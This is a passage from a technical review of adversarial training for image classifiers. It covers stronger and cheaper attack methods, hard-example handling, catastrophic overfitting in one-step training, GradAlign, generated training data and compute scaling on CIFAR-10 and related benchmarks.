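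### Attacks that search better than PGD

The flattening after ten steps could mean that PGD can no longer improve the attack, but that a better optimiser might. Xiong and Hsieh (2020) tested this in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*. On MNIST, they first kept PGD but chose each step size by line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. Training with this attack raised robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% under the line-search attack. Every halving needs another evaluation of the loss, so the method was too slow for regular use.

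They then replaced PGD's fixed rule with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It has only 120 parameters and works on one pixel at a time. At each step it takes in the loss gradient at that pixel and its memory of earlier steps, and outputs how much to change the pixel. Training alternates between updating this optimiser to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Learning an optimiser is realistic because the thousands of inner maximisations in a training run share the same classifier and loss, and differ only in the photograph and its label.

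The learned attack was more efficient than PGD. Against a Wide ResNet with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ten PGD steps reduced accuracy to 46.64%, ten steps of the learned attack to 45.41%, and 100 PGD steps to 45.13%. Training on the learned attack improved robustness only slightly. The lowest robust accuracy over five test attacks rose from 45.13% to 45.98% with standard adversarial training, and from 52.68% to 54.11% with TRADES, a variant that trains on the clean photograph and penalises changes in the model's prediction under attack.

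Xiong and Hsieh did not test with AutoAttack, and the learned optimiser roughly doubled the training time. They gave every method ten steps, so the comparison does not show whether twenty steps of plain PGD would have done as well in the same time. Training against a stronger attack than PGD can apparently still improve robustness, but an attack almost as strong as 100 PGD steps added only about a point.

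An attack that works well in testing can even make a worse training attack. Gowal and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in the training attack with the margin between the leading wrong class and the correct one, which researchers often prefer for test attacks. The resulting network had higher robust accuracy than one trained with cross-entropy under a 40-step PGD test that used the same margin (54.72% against 53.87%), but lower robust accuracy under the stronger mixture of attacks (48.79% against 50.80%).

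Gowal and colleagues call this a sign of gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop leading attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. Robey and colleagues later got a slight improvement with BETA, which targets each wrong class separately. Gowal and colleagues' attack instead follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest. That may explain the different results, but these experiments don't compare the two versions directly.

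### Examples that are hard before any attack

These methods all change the attack but use every training photograph. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether some photographs should be in the training set. They scored the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 photograph by how often a network misclassified the unattacked version during training. A photograph may be difficult because it is atypical or because its label is wrong. This difficulty doesn't depend on attack strength, which is how thoroughly the program searches the perturbation set.

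Dropping the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training photographs raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while dropping the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. But training without the hard photographs also reduced clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. The 1.56-point gain in robust accuracy is about three times what Gowal and colleagues got from raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 16.

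Lee and colleagues attribute the result to memorisation. The network learned to resist attacks on up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest photographs when they were in the training set, but its robust accuracy on them was 0% when they were left out, so training on the other photographs did not help. Easy photographs showed no such gap. In a full training run, the network began to fit attacked versions of the hard photographs after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and robust accuracy on test data began to fall at the same time. That makes memorisation a plausible cause of robust overfitting.

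One experiment compared networks trained on only the 10,000 easiest photographs with networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was similar, at 78.46% for the easiest and 77.60% for the hardest. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.56% for the easiest and 8.68% for the hardest, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

Difficulty and attack strength are separate, but stronger attacks shift training further towards hard examples. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ pulls on the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$. Suppose a hard example has a margin of 0.5 and an easy one a margin of 4, and an attack lowers both by 1. The hard example's pull rises from 0.38 to 0.62, while the easy one's rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this effect for linear classifiers, and in their experiments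 dropping hard photographs helped less as $\varepsilon$ shrank.

Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy, but the proof assumes that such examples contain no feature that survives an attack and still helps on new data. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the claim rests mainly on their experiments, and those results depend on which attack is used for testing. When they dropped the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under adaptive auto attack, the strong attack they relied on, but fell slightly under PGD, from 56.44% to 56.18%.

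Lee and colleagues' own remedy is to keep the hard photographs but train the model to be less certain about them. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1. They lower this target in proportion to a photograph's difficulty and spread the remainder over the other classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Lowering the target by the same average amount, but equally for all photographs, gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%.

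On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same remedy raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack. Most of the apparent gain under PGD arose because PGD failed to find adversarial examples.

### Steps, schedule and examples in practice

For image classifiers at the usual limit, a sensible default is about ten PGD steps, large enough together to cross the allowed range. Sixteen steps require 55% more passes and add only about half a point of robust accuracy. A slightly larger $\varepsilon$ during training is worth trying first because it requires no extra passes. Gowal and colleagues trained with a limit of 9.6 brightness levels, tested at 8, and got 51.81% robust accuracy instead of 50.80%. The gain shrank to 0.36 points with additional training images, and when they used TRADES with those images, a larger limit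 made the network less robust.

Starting with weak attacks is easier to justify as a way to save computation than as a way to gain robustness, because the evidence that it improves robustness predates AutoAttack. The schedules of Wang and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues both end with their strongest attacks, so the savings should come from the early epochs.

The least settled choice is which photographs to attack at full strength. Friendly adversarial training already attacks the hardest ones only weakly, perhaps as a side effect, because the model often misclassifies them before any attack and the search stops almost at once. Lee and colleagues instead attack them at full strength and soften the label. Another option is to drop them, but the right share has to be found by experiment. With attacks of 8 brightness levels, robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the photographs were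 dropped and then declined. With attacks of 2 levels, dropping even 10% lowered it from 83.04% to 82.70%.

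## Making the attack cheaper, and noticing when training collapses

With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes eleven passes through the network instead of one, so a run that would take 100 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) takes about 1,100. The timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this count. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 13.1 seconds with one pass per update, 25.4 seconds with a one-step attack and 104.9 seconds with a seven-step attack.

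The multiple can be smaller, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed a small network on MNIST. An epoch took about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 seconds per attack step, so ten-step training took about six times as long as ordinary training. Large datasets still require a lot of computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines with one GPU each to run PGD training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

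### Early failures of one-step training

A one-step attack would cut the 1,100 GPU-hours to about 200. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried this on ImageNet with a variant of FGSM that changes every pixel to raise the probability of the class the network rates least likely. This training raised accuracy under one-step attacks of up to 16 brightness levels from 29.5% to 73.9%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But when the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

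The one-step results already included a warning sign. Accuracy was almost the same at 16 levels as at 2 (73.5%), even though the larger perturbation set includes every perturbation in the smaller one and many more. Under the multi-step attack, accuracy fell from 29.1% at 2 levels to 1.5% at 16.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could be more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, which they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the alteration, and the result is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. For the linear classifier with weights $(2,-1,0.5)$, FGSM changes every positive input by $\varepsilon(-1,1,-1)$ and every negative input by $\varepsilon(1,-1,1)$. A more flexible model could ignore the original input and recognise which pattern FGSM had added.

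Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, or when it took several steps. They therefore recommend computing one-step test attacks from the network's own predicted label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even from attacks that did not use the correct label. Its different explanation is that after one-step training, a small move along the gradient can lower the loss. When that happens, attacked photographs are easier to classify than clean ones, whether or not they carry a hidden label.

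That explanation is close to gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from the attack but doesn't remove them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why one-step training invites it. The training loss is low if the model resists every allowed alteration, but it is also low if

$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y;\theta)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)$$

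Here $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is the input that the one-step attack produces. The weights affect both sides of this inequality, so training can succeed by weakening the attack.

An example with one coordinate shows how. The attacker may change the coordinate by any $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, and a two-class model has the loss $0.5+0.5d$. FGSM moves to $d=1$, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.0. Suppose training then changes the loss to $0.5+0.5\sin(\pi d)$. The slope at $d=0$ is still positive, so FGSM still moves to $d=1$, but the loss there is now only 0.5. The training loss has halved, while the worst-case loss is still 1.0, at $d=0.5$. A two-class model errs when its cross-entropy exceeds 0.69, so FGSM has missed an adversarial example. PGD with steps of 0.25 would find it in two steps.

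Tramèr and colleagues found such bends in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but they pointed the wrong way.

The clearest symptom was that the trained network made more errors on attacks computed on another network than on attacks computed on itself. Its error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples built with its own gradients and 36.3% on examples built on an undefended network of a different design. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this result is a strong sign of gradient masking.

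As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples computed on other networks with fixed weights. The model in training can't weaken those attacks. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, improved robustness to attacks transferred from networks not used in training. It was designed for attackers without access to the model's weights, an easier case than the one PGD training addresses.

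### Two updates from one backward pass

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the repeated attack steps but removes the separate passes for them. Backpropagation can produce the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one pass, while PGD training uses only one of them per pass. As Wong and colleagues describe the method, the program computes both gradients for a batch at the current alteration. It updates the weights to lower the loss and moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ to raise it, then repeats this on the same batch, typically eight times. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final alteration.

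To offset the repeats, the program goes through the dataset only an eighth as many times as in ordinary training, so the total number of passes through the network is the same. The drawbacks are that each weight update uses an alteration computed for slightly older weights, and that the network sees the same photographs eight times in a row.

On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original CIFAR-10 recipes took 4,966 minutes for seven-step PGD and 674 minutes for free training. The published robust accuracies were only about half a point apart, though the networks and tests differed. Most of this time saving disappeared when Wong and colleagues improved the general training techniques for both methods, adding half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls once during the run. To reach 45% robust accuracy, PGD then needed 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, while free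 training needed 80 much shorter epochs and 17.4 minutes.

### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training, unlike FGSM, starts each attack from a non-zero alteration, and they suspected that this was why it worked. So they gave FGSM a random start, which amounts to PGD with a single, larger step.

With a step size of $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, or 10 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, this method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on one GPU. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 2 levels, training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for free training. Robust accuracy was about the same (43.4% against 43.3%), but clean accuracy was lower (60.9% against 64.4%).

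Earlier one-step training led to gradient masking, so there is good reason to suspect it here too. Wong and colleagues tested each network using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. On small MNIST networks, they also computed robustness exactly, with a solver that does not depend on gradients. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the network trained with one step was provably robust on 96.8% of test digits, compared with 96.7% for the network trained with PGD.

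In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training with one step from a random start was faster than PGD training but less robust. With the same faster training techniques, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, and the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. That trade may still be worthwhile, but the results don't quite support their conclusion that the two methods are equally effective. The one-step method was also fragile. Its robust accuracy was 0% without the random start, and also when the random start was kept but the step size was raised to 16 levels.

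### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks in these failed runs were reasonably robust at first and then lost almost all robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced it to a loss of linearity near the inputs. FGSM finds the worst alteration exactly if the gradient is the same throughout the perturbation set. They measured how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment,

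$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x,y;\theta),\;\nabla_xL(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random alteration and the average runs over inputs and alterations. The value is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the gradients at the two points are unrelated. In the one-coordinate example, the straight loss has an alignment of 1. The sine-shaped loss has an alignment of 0, because its slope has the same sign as at $d=0$ for exactly half of the possible values of $\eta$.

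A freshly initialised network has high gradient alignment (0.85 in one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks), so FGSM finds nearly the worst alteration and training on it produces real robustness. The collapse begins later, when the weights reach a point where the loss bends within $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. FGSM then overshoots, and its examples become easy for the network. This lowers the training loss, so further updates strengthen the bend. FGSM no longer finds the inputs on which the network fails, so nothing in the loss pushes the network back.

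For a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, this happened around epoch 23:

| Measured on test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who logs only the loss on the training attack would see a sudden improvement. The 86.7% accuracy under FGSM is about as high as the clean accuracy of such networks (85.2% on average over five runs), which resembles label leaking. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%, so a growing gap between the two is another warning sign. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same pattern on a Wide ResNet, with similar losses early in training and a large difference at the end.

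Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the cause directly in a network with one layer of four filters, whose training collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In one dimension, such a filter has weights $(-1,2,-1)$. It outputs 0 on three equal pixels, but if the middle pixel rises by $\varepsilon$ and its neighbours fall by $\varepsilon$, it outputs $4\varepsilon$. On unaltered photographs the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLU units that followed it were off and passed no gradient to the attack. A little noise switched nearly half of these units on. FGSM computes its gradient at the unaltered photograph, so the gradient did not include them.

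When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse, so the mechanism there is less certain.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, so a network trained on it could become robust to changes of that size but not to smaller ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples in which they had pushed every pixel's change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the smaller changes were not needed.

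They argue that the random start helps mainly because it makes the alteration smaller. A step that begins at a random point often ends short of the limit. With $a=\alpha/\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac{a^2}{2}-\tfrac{a^3}{6}}$$

For $a=1.25$ this is $0.89\varepsilon$, or about 7 levels out of 8. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the attack is less likely to overshoot a bend. For $a=2$ the formula gives the full $\varepsilon$, because such a step takes every pixel to the limit from any starting point. This matches the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at 16 levels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the effect of step length by training with plain FGSM and a step of 7 levels. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for a random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the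 full step.

If this is right, a random start only delays collapse until $\varepsilon$ is larger. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest workable $\varepsilon$ from 6 levels to 9, and at 10 levels robust accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet at 6 levels, training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not collapse and reached 20.6% robust accuracy. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run and may not be typical, but the results suggest that a method that works on a small dataset may fail on a larger one.

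### Early stopping

Detecting the collapse takes little computation. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attack one batch of training photographs with five-step PGD and stop the run if accuracy suddenly drops. With 128 photographs in a batch, an epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about 780 passes through the network, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation.

Stopping early, however, works poorly as a cure. When Wong and colleagues kept the last good network from an FGSM run without a random start, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%, against 85.2% for the full run. This is probably because the network missed the low learning rates at the end of the schedule, when training normally settles. Robust accuracy suffers as well. At 16 levels, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% from one-step training with a random start and early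 stopping, compared with 30.7% from ten-step PGD. The check is therefore most useful for detecting when to go back to a checkpoint and change the attack.

### Keeping the loss close to linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The penalty grows if the network lowers its loss by curving the loss surface. Computing it requires no search, because the program only compares the gradient at each photograph with the gradient at one random point nearby.

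But the weight update has to differentiate through those gradients, which is called double backpropagation and makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The table below compares Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. The cost column estimates passes through the dataset from the number of epochs and attack steps, with one epoch of ordinary training as the unit.

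| Training attack | Cost | Clean accuracy, 8 levels | Robust accuracy, 8 levels | Robust accuracy, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 60 | 84.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 96 | 77.9% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 180 | 81.0% | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 90 | 82.2% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 330 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 33.2% |

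At 8 levels, two-step PGD seems to offer the best trade-off between robustness and compute. It is slightly more robust than GradAlign with about half the compute, and within two points of ten-step PGD with little more than a quarter of the compute. GradAlign becomes worth its extra compute at 16 levels, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some of its five runs. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD prevented the collapse and gave 29.8% robust accuracy.

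These figures come from PGD tests, and AutoAttack gives lower ones. At 8 levels, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 44.5% for GradAlign and 42.8% for the random start. GradAlign still led, but by 1.7 points instead of 2.5. At 16 levels, GradAlign's accuracy was only 20.6%, so the larger limit is much further from solved than it appears from the table.

GradAlign did not prevent robust overfitting, the slower decline in robustness late in training. Runs longer than 30 epochs ended slightly less robust, but none collapsed, even after 200 epochs.

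In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which avoids the double backpropagation. It adds stronger noise to the photograph than earlier methods did, takes one FGSM step from there, and leaves out the projection back into the perturbation set. They report robustness similar to GradAlign's with about a third of the computation. This result counts against the view that noise helps by making alterations smaller. If the noise ranges up to $2\varepsilon$ and the step is $\varepsilon$, the typical change per pixel is about $1.5\varepsilon$, well above FGSM's. Shortening the steps is evidently not the only way to delay the collapse.

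### Generator networks and stored attacks

Ordinary PGD starts each search from scratch and discards the result. An amortised attack trains a second network, the generator, to output an alteration directly. The computation needed to learn to attack is spread over the whole run, and one pass through the generator replaces the ten attack steps. AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a generator to take a photograph and output an alteration that fools a given classifier. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, Jiang and colleagues train the generator and the classifier together, so that the generator can adapt as the classifier changes.

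Xiong and Hsieh's learned optimiser, by contrast, doesn't reduce the number of passes, because it still needs a gradient from the classifier at every attack step. The drawback of the generator is that it has to produce a strong attack on every photograph from one fixed set of weights, while PGD searches for each photograph separately. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that the two networks would need careful balancing. If the classifier overpowers the generator, training has the same problem as with FGSM, because the loss is low only on weak attacks.

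A simpler option is to store each photograph's alteration and start the next epoch's attack from it. The search can then continue over many epochs, even if each epoch takes only one step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that starting from stored alterations gives better robustness than starting at random, but uses a random start in its own method because storing alterations takes up memory. At one byte per colour value, they need about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and nearly 200 gigabytes for ImageNet at the usual image size.

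In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) reuse old attacks for a different purpose. In a small two-dimensional problem, they observed that the decision boundary shifted towards the current epoch's adversarial examples, and the network began to misclassify some from the previous epoch. MemLoss therefore keeps the previous epoch's examples and adds a loss term that penalises the network when its predictions on them differ from those on the clean photographs. The term has more weight for examples where the network gives the correct class a low probability.

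On CIFAR-10, adding MemLoss to TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.8% to 49.8%, and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, robust accuracy rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. MemLoss still runs a new ten-step attack for every batch, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. The old examples don't have to be regenerated, but the network has to process them again. Mahdi and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its robustness on the test set, which probably makes all their figures a little too high.

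### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim's proposal of August 2026 removes the search. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay switched on, so its sensitivity near an input depends on what the ReLUs do there. For each layer, the method subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it. A unit with a value of $-0.3$ outputs 0, so its difference is 0.3. The method then passes these differences through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives one vector of class scores per layer. During training, it adds a randomly scaled copy of each vector to the network's actual scores and penalises any change in the prediction. This requires extra forward computation but no gradient with respect to the pixels.

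Johnson and Rim first checked that the method identifies directions that matter to an attacker. On a network with ordinary training, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of digits. Its success rate fell to 9.2% when they removed the part of each alteration that lay in the seven input directions associated with the ReLUs, but only to 25.4% when they removed seven random directions instead.

Training with Johnson and Rim's method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD and 7.8 seconds for a one-step attack. They limited the Euclidean size of the alteration to a fraction of the digit's size. At a limit of 2%, their network had a robust accuracy of 98.97%, almost equal to the 99.02% of 40-step PGD training, but ordinary training also reached 98.63%, so there was little robustness to gain. At 15%, their method reached 60.3%, 40-step PGD 76.0% and three-step PGD 72.5%.

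Three-step PGD takes about as long per epoch as the new method, so it is the better choice at larger limits. Johnson and Rim tested only a four-layer network on MNIST and do not claim that the new method works on larger images.

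## Choosing data, model size and compute

A network can resist almost every attack on its training photographs and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it classified nearly all the attacked training photographs correctly. On test photographs its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training photographs. Since PGD produced few errors on the training set that were left to correct, a shortage of training data is a likely cause of the network's remaining weakness on new photographs.

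### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues analysed a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each input has $d$ coordinates. A positive example is a fixed centre $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise, and a negative example is $-\theta$ plus Gaussian noise. The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$, where $c$ is a small constant. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to sum over many coordinates to separate the classes.

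A simple learner takes $n$ examples, flips the sign of the negative ones and uses the average as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. The weights are then $\theta$ plus leftover noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On an unaltered input, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels and the margin is around $d$. An attacker can lower the margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and absolute values don't cancel. As long as noise dominates the weights, that sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d/\sqrt n$, so the margin typically stays positive only if

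$$0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma d}{\sqrt n}<d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

For example, let $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, with every coordinate of $\theta$ at $1$ or $-1$. A classifier built from one example has an average margin of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it errs on roughly one input in 20,000. The attacker can subtract about 10,170 from the margin, which makes the classifier wrong more than half the time. With four examples, the attacker can subtract only about 5,400, and fewer than one attacked input in a thousand is misclassified. If $d$ grows to 100 million and $\sigma$ to 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but it takes about 100 to classify even half of the attacked inputs correctly.

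Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, up to a constant, no learning method has an expected robust accuracy much above 50%, which is what a classifier gets by giving every input the same answer. The theorem concerns Gaussian data, so it doesn't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

Robustness can be much easier to learn from other kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all $1$ or $-1$, with each class tending towards its own pattern. A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any alteration smaller than 1, and then one example is enough again. Handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network gave almost the best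 robustness then known, which is a reason to discount defences tested only on MNIST.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem where the amount of data needed for robust classification grows exponentially with the dimension. All but one of the coordinates are random signs, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign equals the label. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by setting that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier has to compute the label from the other signs, and training examples give no information about combinations they don't include. With 16 signs there are 65,536 combinations, so 1,000 examples cover at most 1.5% of them, and robust accuracy averages at most 50.8% over all possible functions.

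Photographs are far more regular than that, but they also contain a weak signal that is easily erased. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into its 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. They discarded the first 512, leaving about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% test accuracy. An ordinary network trained on just the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variance, reached only about 43%. When they kept the first 16 components and the last 2,560 and removed those in between, ordinary training gave 86% accuracy and robust training gave 35%.

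For their measurements on real data, they used Lipschitz networks, whose layers can't enlarge a difference between two inputs. This let them calculate a guaranteed robust accuracy without searching for adversarial examples, so the results don't depend on the quality of an attack. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy for perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.14. Extra computation on the same data helped much less, and its effect levelled off.

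### Robust overfitting

The shortage of data also affects how robust accuracy changes during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter described the pattern in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). At first, robust accuracy rises on both training and test photographs, and it jumps when the learning rate first drops. Soon afterwards, test accuracy peaks and then declines, while training accuracy keeps rising to the end of the run. In the PGD runs of Robey and colleagues, robust test accuracy fell about four points from its peak.

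Ordinary image classifiers usually tolerate long training much better than adversarially trained ones. Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that memorisation causes the difference. An adversarially trained network has to memorise a whole neighbourhood around each photograph, but it has ample capacity to do so. Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that normally vary the photographs. One network became almost perfectly robust on the training set at a Euclidean limit of 1, seven times the usual limit, but it did much worse on the test set at every limit.

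The standard remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out photographs. It works better here than against catastrophic overfitting because robust accuracy peaks after the learning rate has dropped.

Early stopping also reduced the apparent advantage of newer training methods. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network at 53.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES, which had been the main improvement on plain PGD training, has 53.08%, and Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04%. However, Rice and colleagues' network is twice as wide as the other two, so part of its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network comes from size.

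### Generated images as extra training data

Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't supply the missing data. One way to supply it is to collect more photographs. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of their largest network from 57.14% to 65.87%, mainly by adding 500,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Many tasks have no such collection, so researchers turned to images from generative models.

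The most successful generators have been diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in several steps. The result is an ordinary labelled image, such as a new picture of a frog, that isn't designed to fool a classifier. The training program then attacks it as it would attack a photograph, using ten PGD steps in most of this work. The generator therefore gives the attacks new starting points but doesn't change the inner maximisation.

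The RobustBench results for one architecture, a Wide ResNet with 267 million parameters, show the progress on CIFAR-10. The entry with 100 million generated images comes from a later paper by Gowal and colleagues, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The last entry comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
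|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes differ in other ways too, so the gains in the table can't be attributed to the images alone. Still, training with generated images matched the robust accuracy of training with the outside photographs, and images from a better generator raised it by more than four points with half as many images.

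It is unclear why generated images help, since the diffusion models that produced them learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs. One plausible explanation is that a network can't memorise an image's neighbourhood if it sees the image only once or a few times. The network itself doesn't need to train on the original photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

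### What extra compute buys

More images and larger networks both require more computation, and two studies measured the return on it. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. They varied the size of the network from 36 to 266 million parameters, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the loss, the activation function and the length of training, and trained with or without a million generated images. They then sorted the runs by computation, took the most robust network at each level and fitted a curve:

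$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\propto\;(\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.02, so a network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 66% would take about 14,000 times the computation. That estimate is imprecise because the exponent has only one significant digit. If the true value were 0.015, the factor would be less than 600. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra computation produces much smaller gains than it does in ordinary training.

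The runs are better evidence about larger networks and longer attacks than about larger datasets, because no network received more than a million generated images. Robustness depended heavily on the loss and on whether the weights were averaged over time when training used no generated images. Those choices mattered less once the images were added, and the size of the network mattered more.

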